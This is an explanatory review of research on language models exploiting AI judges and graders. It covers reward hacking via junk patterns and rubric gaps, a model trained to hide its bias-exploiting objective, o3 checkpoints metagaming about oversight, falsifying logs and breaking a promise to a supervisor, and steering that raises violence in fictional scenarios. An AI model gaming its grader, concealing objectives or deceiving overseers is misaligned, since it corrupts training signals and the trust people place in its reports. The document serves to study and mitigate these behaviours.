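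The researchers then ran ten further tests and recorded each prediction before training. Six of them used much less junk, with two patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The other four repeated earlier runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, as a developer might do after discovering it. The table shows how often each measure correctly named the first pattern that the candidate exploited:

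| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with little junk (6) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Candidate's frequency alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The 12 main runs are not fully independent, since they started from only three versions of the model. But the runs with little junk each had their own starting model and gave the same result. Doubling the exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

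When the researchers blocked the pattern that the candidate had exploited in the original run, the candidate exploited a different one, starting only 10 or 20 steps later than before. In several runs, a second pattern with a higher false-positive rate later replaced the first. Exposure does not predict these later changes because it describes only the candidate before training.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict its safety as a source of rewards. One judge was 97.9% accurate but accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, and candidates exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model its developers had built it from was only 93.3% accurate but accepted the bracket on 13% of problems, and a candidate exploited it in one run of three. Both judges trained the same three starting models, so the difference came from the judges. The candidates had no description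 of either judge, but the scores alone led them to behave differently.

Some newer judges still accept such junk. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted the bracket on 85% of problems but almost never accepted the other test strings. Qwen3.8-27B, from the same year, accepted each of the 14 strings on at most 1.5% of problems. The researchers did not train candidates on its scores because they did not expect the candidates to exploit it.

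### Why hard problems made exploitation more likely

The candidate exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original model had solved just once or twice in eight attempts. It did so in 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs on hard and easy problems.

The explanation lies in how the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), turns scores into updates. It compares each answer with the others written for the same problem. The size of the push towards an answer, called its advantage, is

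advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the judge gives 1 point for an answer it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. If it accepts only one answer in a group of eight, that answer has an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts seven, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.35. On a problem the candidate can't solve, a junk answer that is the only one accepted therefore gets seven times the advantage it would get if it were one of seven accepted answers. In the actual runs, the judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and about two thirds of those to easy ones, so each successful exploit got about 2.6 times as much advantage on the hard set.

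The same formula shows when a candidate will not learn to exploit a flaw in the judge. If the judge accepts a pattern less often than the candidate's other answers, the pattern has a negative advantage on average and training discourages it. This probably explains the one wrong prediction in the table. The judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems, barely more than the 26% of the candidate's answers it accepted at the start.

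The hard and easy sets also drew on different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. A more serious limit is that the researchers planted the patterns in a single 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained it on problems with whole-number answers. The study shows which of several available flaws a candidate will use first, but not how often a larger model would find such flaws by itself or what it would do with patterns that nobody has listed. Some recent models also reason explicitly about what a grader will reward, which gives them a way to find flaws deliberately.

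### When a taste takes hold

Most judge biases concern the style of a serious answer and are harder to spot than a lone bracket. The biases that Wang and colleagues planted are closer to these stylistic biases. In the six runs that ended in reward hacking, the hacking began between step 68 and step 478.

The researchers link the timing to an odds ratio calculated from the first 60 steps. The ratio is the odds that a successful answer shows the rewarded feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means the feature tends to accompany successful answers, so honest training also spreads it. On the instruction-following tasks, a bias towards certain words had a ratio of 1.09 and took hold at step 116. A bias towards a particular format had a ratio of 0.86 and took hold at step 301, and self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and took hold at step 478.

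In the six runs, the biases that spread first were those that look most like good work. Six runs are few, but the pattern is plausible, and it would make training harder to monitor. For example, a judge might overrate headings, which well-organised answers often have.

### Measuring the gap under rubrics

Developers often give the judge a rubric, hoping to tie its scores to substance. Each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the combined weight of the criteria the judge marks as met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and the judge marks the first two criteria as met, the reward is 0.8. If the judge was wrong about the second, the reward should have been 0.5.

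In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with such rubrics. They compared the training judges with a panel of stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose scores were not used in training. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in some runs, matched the panel's verdicts on single criteria 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. GPT-OSS-120B, the judge in other runs, matched them 92% of the time.

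Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

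The levels probably overstate how much of the score was undeserved, because a criterion on which the judge wavers can count as newly credited repeatedly, while one that the candidate has learned to meet counts once. The rate may also rise because real improvements run out. But the scores themselves show the same pattern. With the weaker judge, the proxy score kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. On HealthBench, which the training had not used, that candidate peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The candidate with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

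The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, read into an answer something it did not state, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one. Candidates with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in exploitation as the 7-billion one.

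Mahmoud and colleagues also measured how much of the rubric the candidate had learned. They had the candidate write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. If the two probabilities are equal, showing the candidate the rubric no longer makes a difference. With the stronger judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training. With the weaker one, it stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could therefore use the end of the shrinking as a signal to stop training, without needing a second judge.

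### Strong judges and incomplete rubrics

Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can only reward what the rubric contains. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the stronger judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

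On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that about 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain. Listing the facts and warnings that belong in a medical answer is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. The model therefore scored higher by adding material, and the number of false claims grew as its answers got longer.

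This result also weakens the evidence from the good HealthBench score, because HealthBench uses rubrics too, and about three quarters of their weight rewards answers for including something. A gold score can miss the same faults as the proxy it is meant to check. But the verdicts without rubrics also came from AI judges. The researchers had compared the panel with human experts on single criteria, but not on overall quality, so human readers might have minded the long answers less. The researchers also trained each configuration only once.

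AI models now write many rubrics, which adds another source of error. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 questions that the supplied evidence could not settle. Depending on the model, 8% to 26% of the rubrics gave a dishonest answer at least as high a score as an honest one. These rates depend heavily on the checker used to detect dishonesty. For one set of 45 rubrics, chosen from the hardest questions, Qin and colleagues found rates of 33%, 76% and 67% with three checkers, although the rubrics, answers and scores were the same. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts, as a complement to methods that change the training.

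### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the candidate's answers on benchmarks it had not trained on. Claude's grade served as the gold score. Claude could not grade every answer in training because it cost 20 times as much per word as GPT-4o-mini.

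For the largest model (8 billion parameters), the gold score on HealthBench-Hard peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On ResearchQA, the science benchmark, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600. Yang and colleagues rely on the two scores moving in opposite directions, not on the size of the gap. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount would create a gap, but it could not make one score fall while the other rises.

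Rubric dropout leaves out a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers to a prompt face the same shortened rubric, so their scores remain comparable, but a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward every time. The table gives the average gold score, in percent, late in training (steps 400 to 600):

| Benchmark and model size | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
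|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the 8B model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the rubric dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Dropout is most useful to a developer who cannot tell when the peak has passed. A developer who can afford the gold judge does better to stop training near the peak. The 8B model trained on full rubrics peaked at 67.5% on ResearchQA, ten points above the late average of the best dropout run.

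The mathematics suggests why the effect is limited. Suppose each criterion has an even chance of staying in, and an answer can gain four points over the rest of the group either through a trick that meets one criterion worth four points or through a broader improvement that meets four criteria worth one point each. Under dropout, both gain two points on average, so the incentive to use the trick remains. But the variance of the gain is 4 for the trick and 1 for the broader improvement, and the noisier signal is slower to learn from. By the same logic, dropout should do little against a bias that affects every criterion, such as a judge's leniency toward answers that sound confident.

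Dropping criteria independently also works poorly when two are near-duplicates, because separate coin tosses remove both only a quarter of the time. Removing near-duplicates together raises this to half, and in the experiments it improved the gold score further at every model size. However, in the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than dropping none. Each setting had only one run, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

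### Gradient regularisation

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) change how the candidate learns without changing the reward. They argue that tricks for fooling a judge tend to be fragile. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer high marks for an odd arrangement of brackets, but a small change to the candidate's weights would spoil the arrangement and lose the reward. The same change would have less effect on the reward for a real skill.

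Their method steers training away from sharp peaks by subtracting a penalty:

objective = average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²

The gradient measures how quickly the reward changes as the weights change, so the penalty is larger where the reward is steeper. The coefficient γ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the main test with an AI judge, small Qwen2.5 models learned to solve school mathematics problems. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. The table shows how many test problems the candidates really solved:

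| Training | 0.5B candidate | 1.5B candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| AI judge, no safeguard | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| AI judge, KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| AI judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% |
| Program that checks the answer, no safeguard | 52.1% | 72.9% |

Without a safeguard, the larger candidate almost completely lost its ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented this, making it more useful than in the 2022 experiments, and gradient regularisation worked better still. With gradient regularisation, a weaker judge produced as good a candidate as a stronger judge did without it. The method adds little computation because most of the training time goes into writing the answers. Even with a safeguard, training on the AI judge's scores produced worse candidates than training with a simple program that checks the answer.

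The theory behind the method is less reassuring for open-ended questions, which have no such program. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could favour a reward that is flat but wrong, though they did not observe this. Many of the preferences that AI judges have shown since 2023 could produce such rewards. A candidate that puts headings on everything will still do so after a small change to its weights, so its reward from a judge that prefers headings would barely change.

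## 2025 to 2026: models that reason about their grader

The habits a candidate model learns from one judge's scores continue even if a different judge takes over. But the model may also learn what its grader rewards and use that information when it answers, in which case new information about the grader would be enough to change its behaviour. To tell the two apart, researchers change what a model has learned about a grader and check whether its behaviour changes too. They call such information a belief, which here means only that the model has absorbed it and that it affects the output.

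### The hidden-objective audit

In 2025, Anthropic ran an exercise in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide this objective. In December, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

The researchers first trained the model on invented articles and reports describing 52 biases of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations, needless decimal places or chocolate in recipes. They then trained it on pairs of its own answers, always favouring the answer that exploited more of the biases. This stage covered 46 biases, and the researchers held out five others by removing every example in which one of them appeared or could have appeared. Finally, they trained the model not to reveal its objective.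 The invented documents also gave it a reason to hide the objective, because they described reward models as severely penalising any admission that flaws in training affect a model's behaviour.

The team tested the five held-out biases and five of the 46 others with 100 prompts each. Training on the pairs had made the model exploit both groups more often, although it had only read about the held-out biases and had never been rewarded for exploiting them. The model seems to have learned something general, roughly to do whatever reward models like, and to have taken the details from the documents. If it had only learned separate habits, a reward for recommending films would not obviously have led it to exploit a bias about chocolate.

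The result depended on the training method. A model trained only to imitate high-scoring answers did not extend the behaviour to the held-out biases. The researchers also examined the finished model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into simpler features. One feature was active both when the model exploited quite different biases and when it read the documents about them. The same feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, so it was not specific to reward models.

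After the final stage, the model almost never admitted its hidden objective when another AI model questioned it, even if the questioner already knew what the objective was. Asking a model whether it is tailoring its answers to its grader is therefore a poor test. But the researchers had planted the objective, so the audit shows only that a model can have one, not that ordinary training produces it.

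### Metagaming during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) looked for signs of something similar in a commercial training run. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. They studied part of the reinforcement learning used to train o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. This part came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's capabilities.

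In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to decide what a character does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. In one test, a model with an impossible programming task reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, and whether they would catch its way around the requirements. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model is wrong about the grader or doesn't decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use.

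The researchers had another AI model read the reasoning and flag metagaming, then counted the share of samples flagged. They also counted a narrower category, alignment-evaluation awareness, in which the model reasons that someone is testing whether it behaves well. On these alignment tests, the share of samples showing this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during training, although the training included no such tests. On capability tests, such as hard engineering problems, it stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. A model can think about how an engineering problem will be scored without suspecting that someone is testing its behavior.

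Incentives also affected how much the model reasoned about its evaluation. In one quiz, the instructions said that a score above a certain threshold would prevent the model's release, and the model reasoned about the evaluation much more as training progressed. There was no such increase when the instructions said that a score below the threshold would prevent release, so the model was not simply mentioning evaluations more often everywhere.

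Longer reasoning does not explain the trend either. In a test called Log Falsification, where a model can avoid a penalty by misreporting measurements, metagaming increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model's ability to tell tests from real use, when asked directly, did not improve significantly, so it seems to have become more inclined to think about oversight without getting better at detecting it. It also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

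Later safety training had mixed effects. Between the end of capabilities training and o3's release, metagaming in Log Falsification fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. On the impossible programming task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In the quiz where a high score would prevent release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

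Even the large fall in Log Falsification is ambiguous. The model may have learned to report honestly for its own sake, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. Similarly, some models in the user-awareness experiments responded to a user's name without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Metagaming was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI found it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, its programming tool, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures cover only reasoning that the model wrote down and reviewers confirmed.

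### What lies outside the scenario

Critics of the concept of metagaming object that the boundary of a scenario exists only in its author's mind. Suppose two people give a model the same programming task in the same words. One thinks the model shouldn't concern itself with grading. The other will grade the result and wants the model to consider what a good result would be. The same reasoning counts as metagaming for the first person and as diligence for the second. The model can't tell which person it is dealing with unless it reasons about the author, who is also outside the scenario.

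In one transcript published with the study, the model is given a multiple-choice question and asked whether that text is part of a process by which developers oversee its behaviour. The model tries to recall which dataset the question comes from. This counts as metagaming, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer without thinking about the question's origin.

A co-author of the study replied that the concept does need a better definition, but that some cases are clear. For example, a model taking a capability test may decide not to cheat because something might be monitoring it, though nothing in the task mentions a monitor. The co-author added that the disputed transcript was included to show how tangled such reasoning can become. The study does not treat metagaming as harmful.

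The objection weakens the individual percentages more than the trend. A figure such as 62.1% depends on how broadly the AI model that flagged the reasoning applied the definition, and the study does not publish the instructions given to that model. An increase over training on the same tasks is harder to explain by a vague definition. But neither side's argument settles whether thoughts about a grader *cause* a model's actions. In one of the tests, reasoning about oversight increased while the rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start.

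### Why a line in the prompt fails

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested the causal question directly. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that satisfied graders only to avoid being retrained would also count, because the definition does not require the model to want reward for its own sake.

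The team's shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking and metagaming. A model that skips difficult software tests out of habit is reward hacking, even if it has no concept of a grader. A model that reasons about its grader and then ignores what the grader rewards is metagaming but not reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the user wants, it acts just like a model that is trying to help the user.

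An experimenter therefore has to make the user's request conflict with what the grader rewards. The easiest way is to describe in the prompt what the grader rewards, and this sometimes works. In one case, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint (a copy saved during training) for a random odd number, and the prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

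Such a test is unreliable for two reasons. First, the model may not believe the prompt, because the preferences in these experiments are deliberately false and often strange, such as a rule from OpenAI's leadership about how to write loops. Second, a capable model may recognise the conflict as a test. In one example, a model chose the user's preference because it expected graders to reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the user preferred. A reward-seeking model can therefore pass a test for reward-seeking by working out what the test rewards. The named-judge experiment of 2025 also relied on a line in the prompt, although it was designed to answer a different question.

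### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning. They trained the model on invented memos, news articles and academic papers written as if some claim were true. After this training, the prompt doesn't need to mention the claim.

Teaching the model only what the grader prefers is not enough to show whether it is trying to please the grader. If it learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and then uses more of them, it may have concluded that users like them too. The team saw a similar inference in early trials. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured list comprehensions and inferred that the leadership would want it to follow the law.

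The full method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, therefore puts two authorities in conflict:

1. The researchers choose a feature with two exclusive options, such as list comprehensions and explicit loops.
2. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and another authority, such as the user, prefers loops.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
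4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

grader gap = R(grader wants comprehensions, user wants loops) − R(grader wants loops, user wants comprehensions)

Here R is the share of programs that use comprehensions. If a model always follows the grader, the first share is 100%, the second is 0%, and the gap is 100 percentage points. If it always follows the user, the gap is −100 points. If it ignores both and uses comprehensions 60% of the time, the gap is zero. A general tendency to use comprehensions therefore cancels out, as does any extra use that comes from the documents making them more familiar.

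When a feature is very common or very rare, its percentage has little room to rise or fall. A model that starts at 98%, for example, can rise by only two points. For most of its averages, the team therefore converts each copy's rate to log-odds, ln(rate / (1 − rate)), and subtracts one copy's value from the other's. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% are both about one unit.

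The researchers used about 4,600 documents for each authority's side of a conflict. The documents described what the authorities preferred but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because a model might have just imitated the example. Besides list comprehensions, the conflicts covered whether to use single or double quotation marks and whether to handle errors quietly or let a program fail at once. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it when writing code.

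### Models trained to please a known authority

The team first tried the method on models whose target they knew, to check that it didn't always point to the grader. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour when the user wanted the opposite.

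On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please the user leaned slightly towards the grader instead. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, and point out that the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Training still moved the model towards the user. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that we learn more from a change in the gap than from whether the gap is above or below zero.

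A more independent check used two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood had trained them by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, where they learned to pass by editing the files that contained the tests. The table compares each with its original version. It shows the average gap in the use of list comprehensions on short Python tasks when the grader was in conflict with each of the three other authorities:

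| Model | Original | After reward-hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files, and the models' training had nothing to do with list comprehensions. The larger gap therefore suggests that learning one way to cheat a grader had made gpt-oss-120b more responsive to graders in general. Redwood had also noticed that this model learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and reasoned about it more openly. The results for Kimi were less consistent, and on one set of tasks its gaps mostly shrank or turned negative. The documents all concerned OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a Chinese model.

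### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, all without safety training. For each checkpoint, the team trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. The copies then did 14 sets of programming tasks.

On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more obedient to every authority in the documents. The grader's gap grew clearly on short Python tasks and on a test about keeping promises, but on two other sets of tasks some gaps stayed about the same or fell slightly.

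Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. In some copies, they instilled the belief that the grader rewarded finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In others, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it could finish its programming task only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

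| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the earlier checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 for the later one. In one transcript, the later checkpoint recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run software tests and that an honest refusal would fail them. It promised never to use the tool and used it anyway. The researchers picked this transcript as a clear example, so it may not be typical.

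The later checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% figure does not show that the experiment made an honest model dishonest. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. For the copies that learned this, keeping the promise meant going against the leadership's supposed wishes, so the model's honesty depended on the grader. Either belief made the earlier checkpoint break fewer promises than before, perhaps because all the documents discussed honesty. That would affect both sets of copies, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them.

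The team found the same pattern in Log Falsification, where the difference was small for the earlier checkpoint and large for the later one. These figures do not describe the released o3, which had been through safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the released model almost never falsified logs. Højmark and colleagues did not apply the contrastive method to that model, though it could show whether the model had become honest or had only learned that graders reward honesty.

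### Doubts about the instilled beliefs

Some of the beliefs were very odd. A code grader might well reward a certain style, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI's leadership issuing a strict policy on quotation marks. If the documents about the grader were more believable to the model, it would seem to side with the grader even if it had no particular tendency to please graders.

Højmark and colleagues accept that such differences can bias the size of a gap, but reply that they used the same documents for every checkpoint, so this bias cannot explain why the gap grew. The reply is strong but not conclusive, since later checkpoints might have been better at spotting an implausible rule. The team checked whether more capable checkpoints absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, and found that neither explained the results. The honesty experiment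 is also less open to the objection, because a demand for honesty from a company's leadership is believable.

Training on documents may not change a model's beliefs at all, only how it talks and acts in tests. Jose and Stastny (2026) examined this in *Shallow Beliefs* by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses in their tests. The model then described reward hacking more favourably and defended this view in debates, so by the usual standards it had acquired the belief.

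Jose and Stastny then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to cheat on programming tasks. Earlier work had found that models that learn to cheat this way can become misaligned in other ways, but not if a prompt during training describes the cheating as acceptable. The belief instilled by the documents had looked convincing and should have had the same effect as that prompt. Instead, models trained on the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without them.

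This does not refute the reward-seeking results, because Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour straight after the document training, with no further reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny also found that documents could steer later training predictably when they created a new association, but had trouble when the documents had to override an old one. A grader's preference about quotation marks is probably new to a model. The idea that OpenAI's leadership would put finishing a task above honesty contradicts much of what a model has read, so the honesty experiment may be more prone to this problem.

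Document training can also change more than the intended belief. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, it made the model more likely to disrupt a monitoring system even before the reinforcement learning began. Højmark and colleagues did not test their models on a wide range of unrelated prompts before and after document training, so they can't rule out side effects. They also needed many attempts to make the method work, and some models recalled the instilled facts when asked directly but not while working on a task. If the method finds no reward-seeking in a new model, the document training may have failed to instill the intended belief.

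Some people who use the newest models every day doubt that the results apply widely. They point out that they can discuss a program's design with a model for hours without it searching for a grader. Many of the models' irritating habits, such as stock phrases, also continue after a user explains that they backfire. A model that flexibly pursued approval would drop them. These critics accept that models adapt to graders in some settings, but think that much everyday misbehaviour is a fixed reflex left over from training.

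One of the researchers behind both studies replied that cheating also occurs fairly regularly in everyday programming. The two views are compatible, because Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Their evidence comes mostly from short programming tasks, and their evidence that reward-seeking grows over training comes from a single training run. Programming tasks often contain obvious signs of grading, such as a list of tests to pass. A request for travel advice in an arena-style comparison contains fewer, so we cannot infer from these results how strongly a candidate would respond to its judge there.

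### Steering towards automated grading

Another way to change what a model assumes about its grader is to alter its internal activity while it writes. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* (2026) did this with Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. It used 270 pairs of prompts written to differ only in the grader. In one prompt of each pair, an automated check would verify the answer, and in the other a human would evaluate it. Averaging the differences in the model's activity gave a steering vector, a pattern that could be added to push the model towards "automated grader" or subtracted to push it towards "human grader".

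The push towards automated grading made the model more likely to kill or leak secrets in fictional workplace scenarios, and more violent and power-seeking in text adventures. The model also gave more answers it knew to be false, sometimes reasoning that the question looked like a trivia test and that such tests often count popular misconceptions as correct. The push towards human grading mostly had the opposite effect. For instance, on tasks that came with a grading rule, the model became more likely to write a better answer that would score lower under the rule.

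Other results did not fit this pattern. Steering towards automated grading made the model deceive less in the text adventures and think more about cheating at chess, though it did not cheat more. Steering towards human grading increased flattery and also increased cheating on a set of impossible programming tasks. The researchers suspect that the model expected a person to read its explanation of the cheating, so the cheating would not mislead anyone.

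The researchers describe the work as an early update and are not sure how to interpret it. It covers one steering vector in one small model, and steering may produce behaviour that no realistic prompt would. They lean towards thinking that the vector changes the model's whole character, because there is no obvious reason for an automated checker to reward killing someone. If so, the experiment does not cleanly measure reward-seeking, which means doing what the model predicts will score well. They also doubt that this model reasons much about graders.

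A reader pointed out in the discussion of the study that the prompts varied both who would grade the answer and what the grader would look for, since the automated check was for correctness and the human judged overall quality. The reader repeated the experiment with a separate vector for each. The table shows the results of gentle steering, first towards the human or quality side and then towards the automated or correctness side. The right-hand column measures how far the model put a stated grading rule ahead of the general quality of its answer.

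| Steering vector | Chose to kill in the fictional scenario | Reward-hacking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both differences together | 54% → 88% | 13 → 23 |
| Only who grades | 72% → 72% | 12 → 23 |
| Only what counts | 56% → 78% | 18 → 15 |
| Random (control) | 66% → 72% | 18 → 17 |

The identity of the grader seems to have driven the reward hacking, while the emphasis on correctness drove the violence. The results in the first column are fragile, because the reader called the work rushed and, with stronger steering, even the random vector shifted the rate of killing by 18 points. Still, the same two effects can be confused when a prompt names an AI judge, because the name may also change what the candidate takes to be a good answer. An experimenter could separate them by giving the same written criteria with every name.

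## Hiding, mixing and replacing judges in arena-style comparisons

The simplest safeguard in an arena with AI judges is to leave the judge's name out of the candidate's prompt. This takes no extra work and prevents the gains that Choi and colleagues measured for named judges, whatever their cause. It doesn't address tastes learned in training, and the candidate or its developer may still be able to identify the judge.

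### Inferring the judge from its verdicts

The best evidence about a judge is usually its past verdicts. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied how much verdicts reveal on their own by training a small classifier to tell whether a person or an AI judge had scored a batch of texts. The classifier used only the scores and features of the texts, such as length, hedging and another model's rating of the style.

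With four judgments per batch, the classifier's F1 score was 99.8% on a dataset where each judgment rates several aspects of an answer, but at best 74.0% where each judgment is a single preference between two answers, as in an arena. Reducing the preference scale to little more than "better" or "worse" lowered F1 from 72.9% to 57.7%. F1 also rose with batch size, from 63.9% for single judgments to 85.0% for batches of 16, and an arena may publish thousands of verdicts by one judge.

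The classifier did not try to tell one AI judge from another, which is harder than telling AI judges from people. A classifier for that might work, since some AI judges were easier to detect than others, and mixing the verdicts of up to ten of them lowered F1 from 99.8% to 66.9% on the first dataset, presumably because each has its own pattern. But a developer would need labelled examples to build one. When Li and colleagues had the language model Qwen3-8B make the distinction itself, it did no better than guessing. Developers who study an arena's published verdicts are therefore more likely to identify a secret judge than candidates that guess while answering.

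### Hiding the candidate from the judge

Chatbot Arena has always hidden the candidates' names from its voters, and AI judges seem to need the same precaution. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a short blog post for each of ten titles. The models then picked the best post for each title and rated all 30 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this without author labels, with true labels and with two sets of false labels.

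Without labels, Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time. That share fell to 11.3% with true labels and rose to 51.4% when the same posts were labeled as Claude's. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels and 18.5% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Preference votes shifted by up to 50 points, while ratings of single qualities moved by no more than 12. The study covers only ten titles and gives no error margins, so the exact figures mean little. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy, because Claude's name helped and Gemini's name hurt with all three judges.

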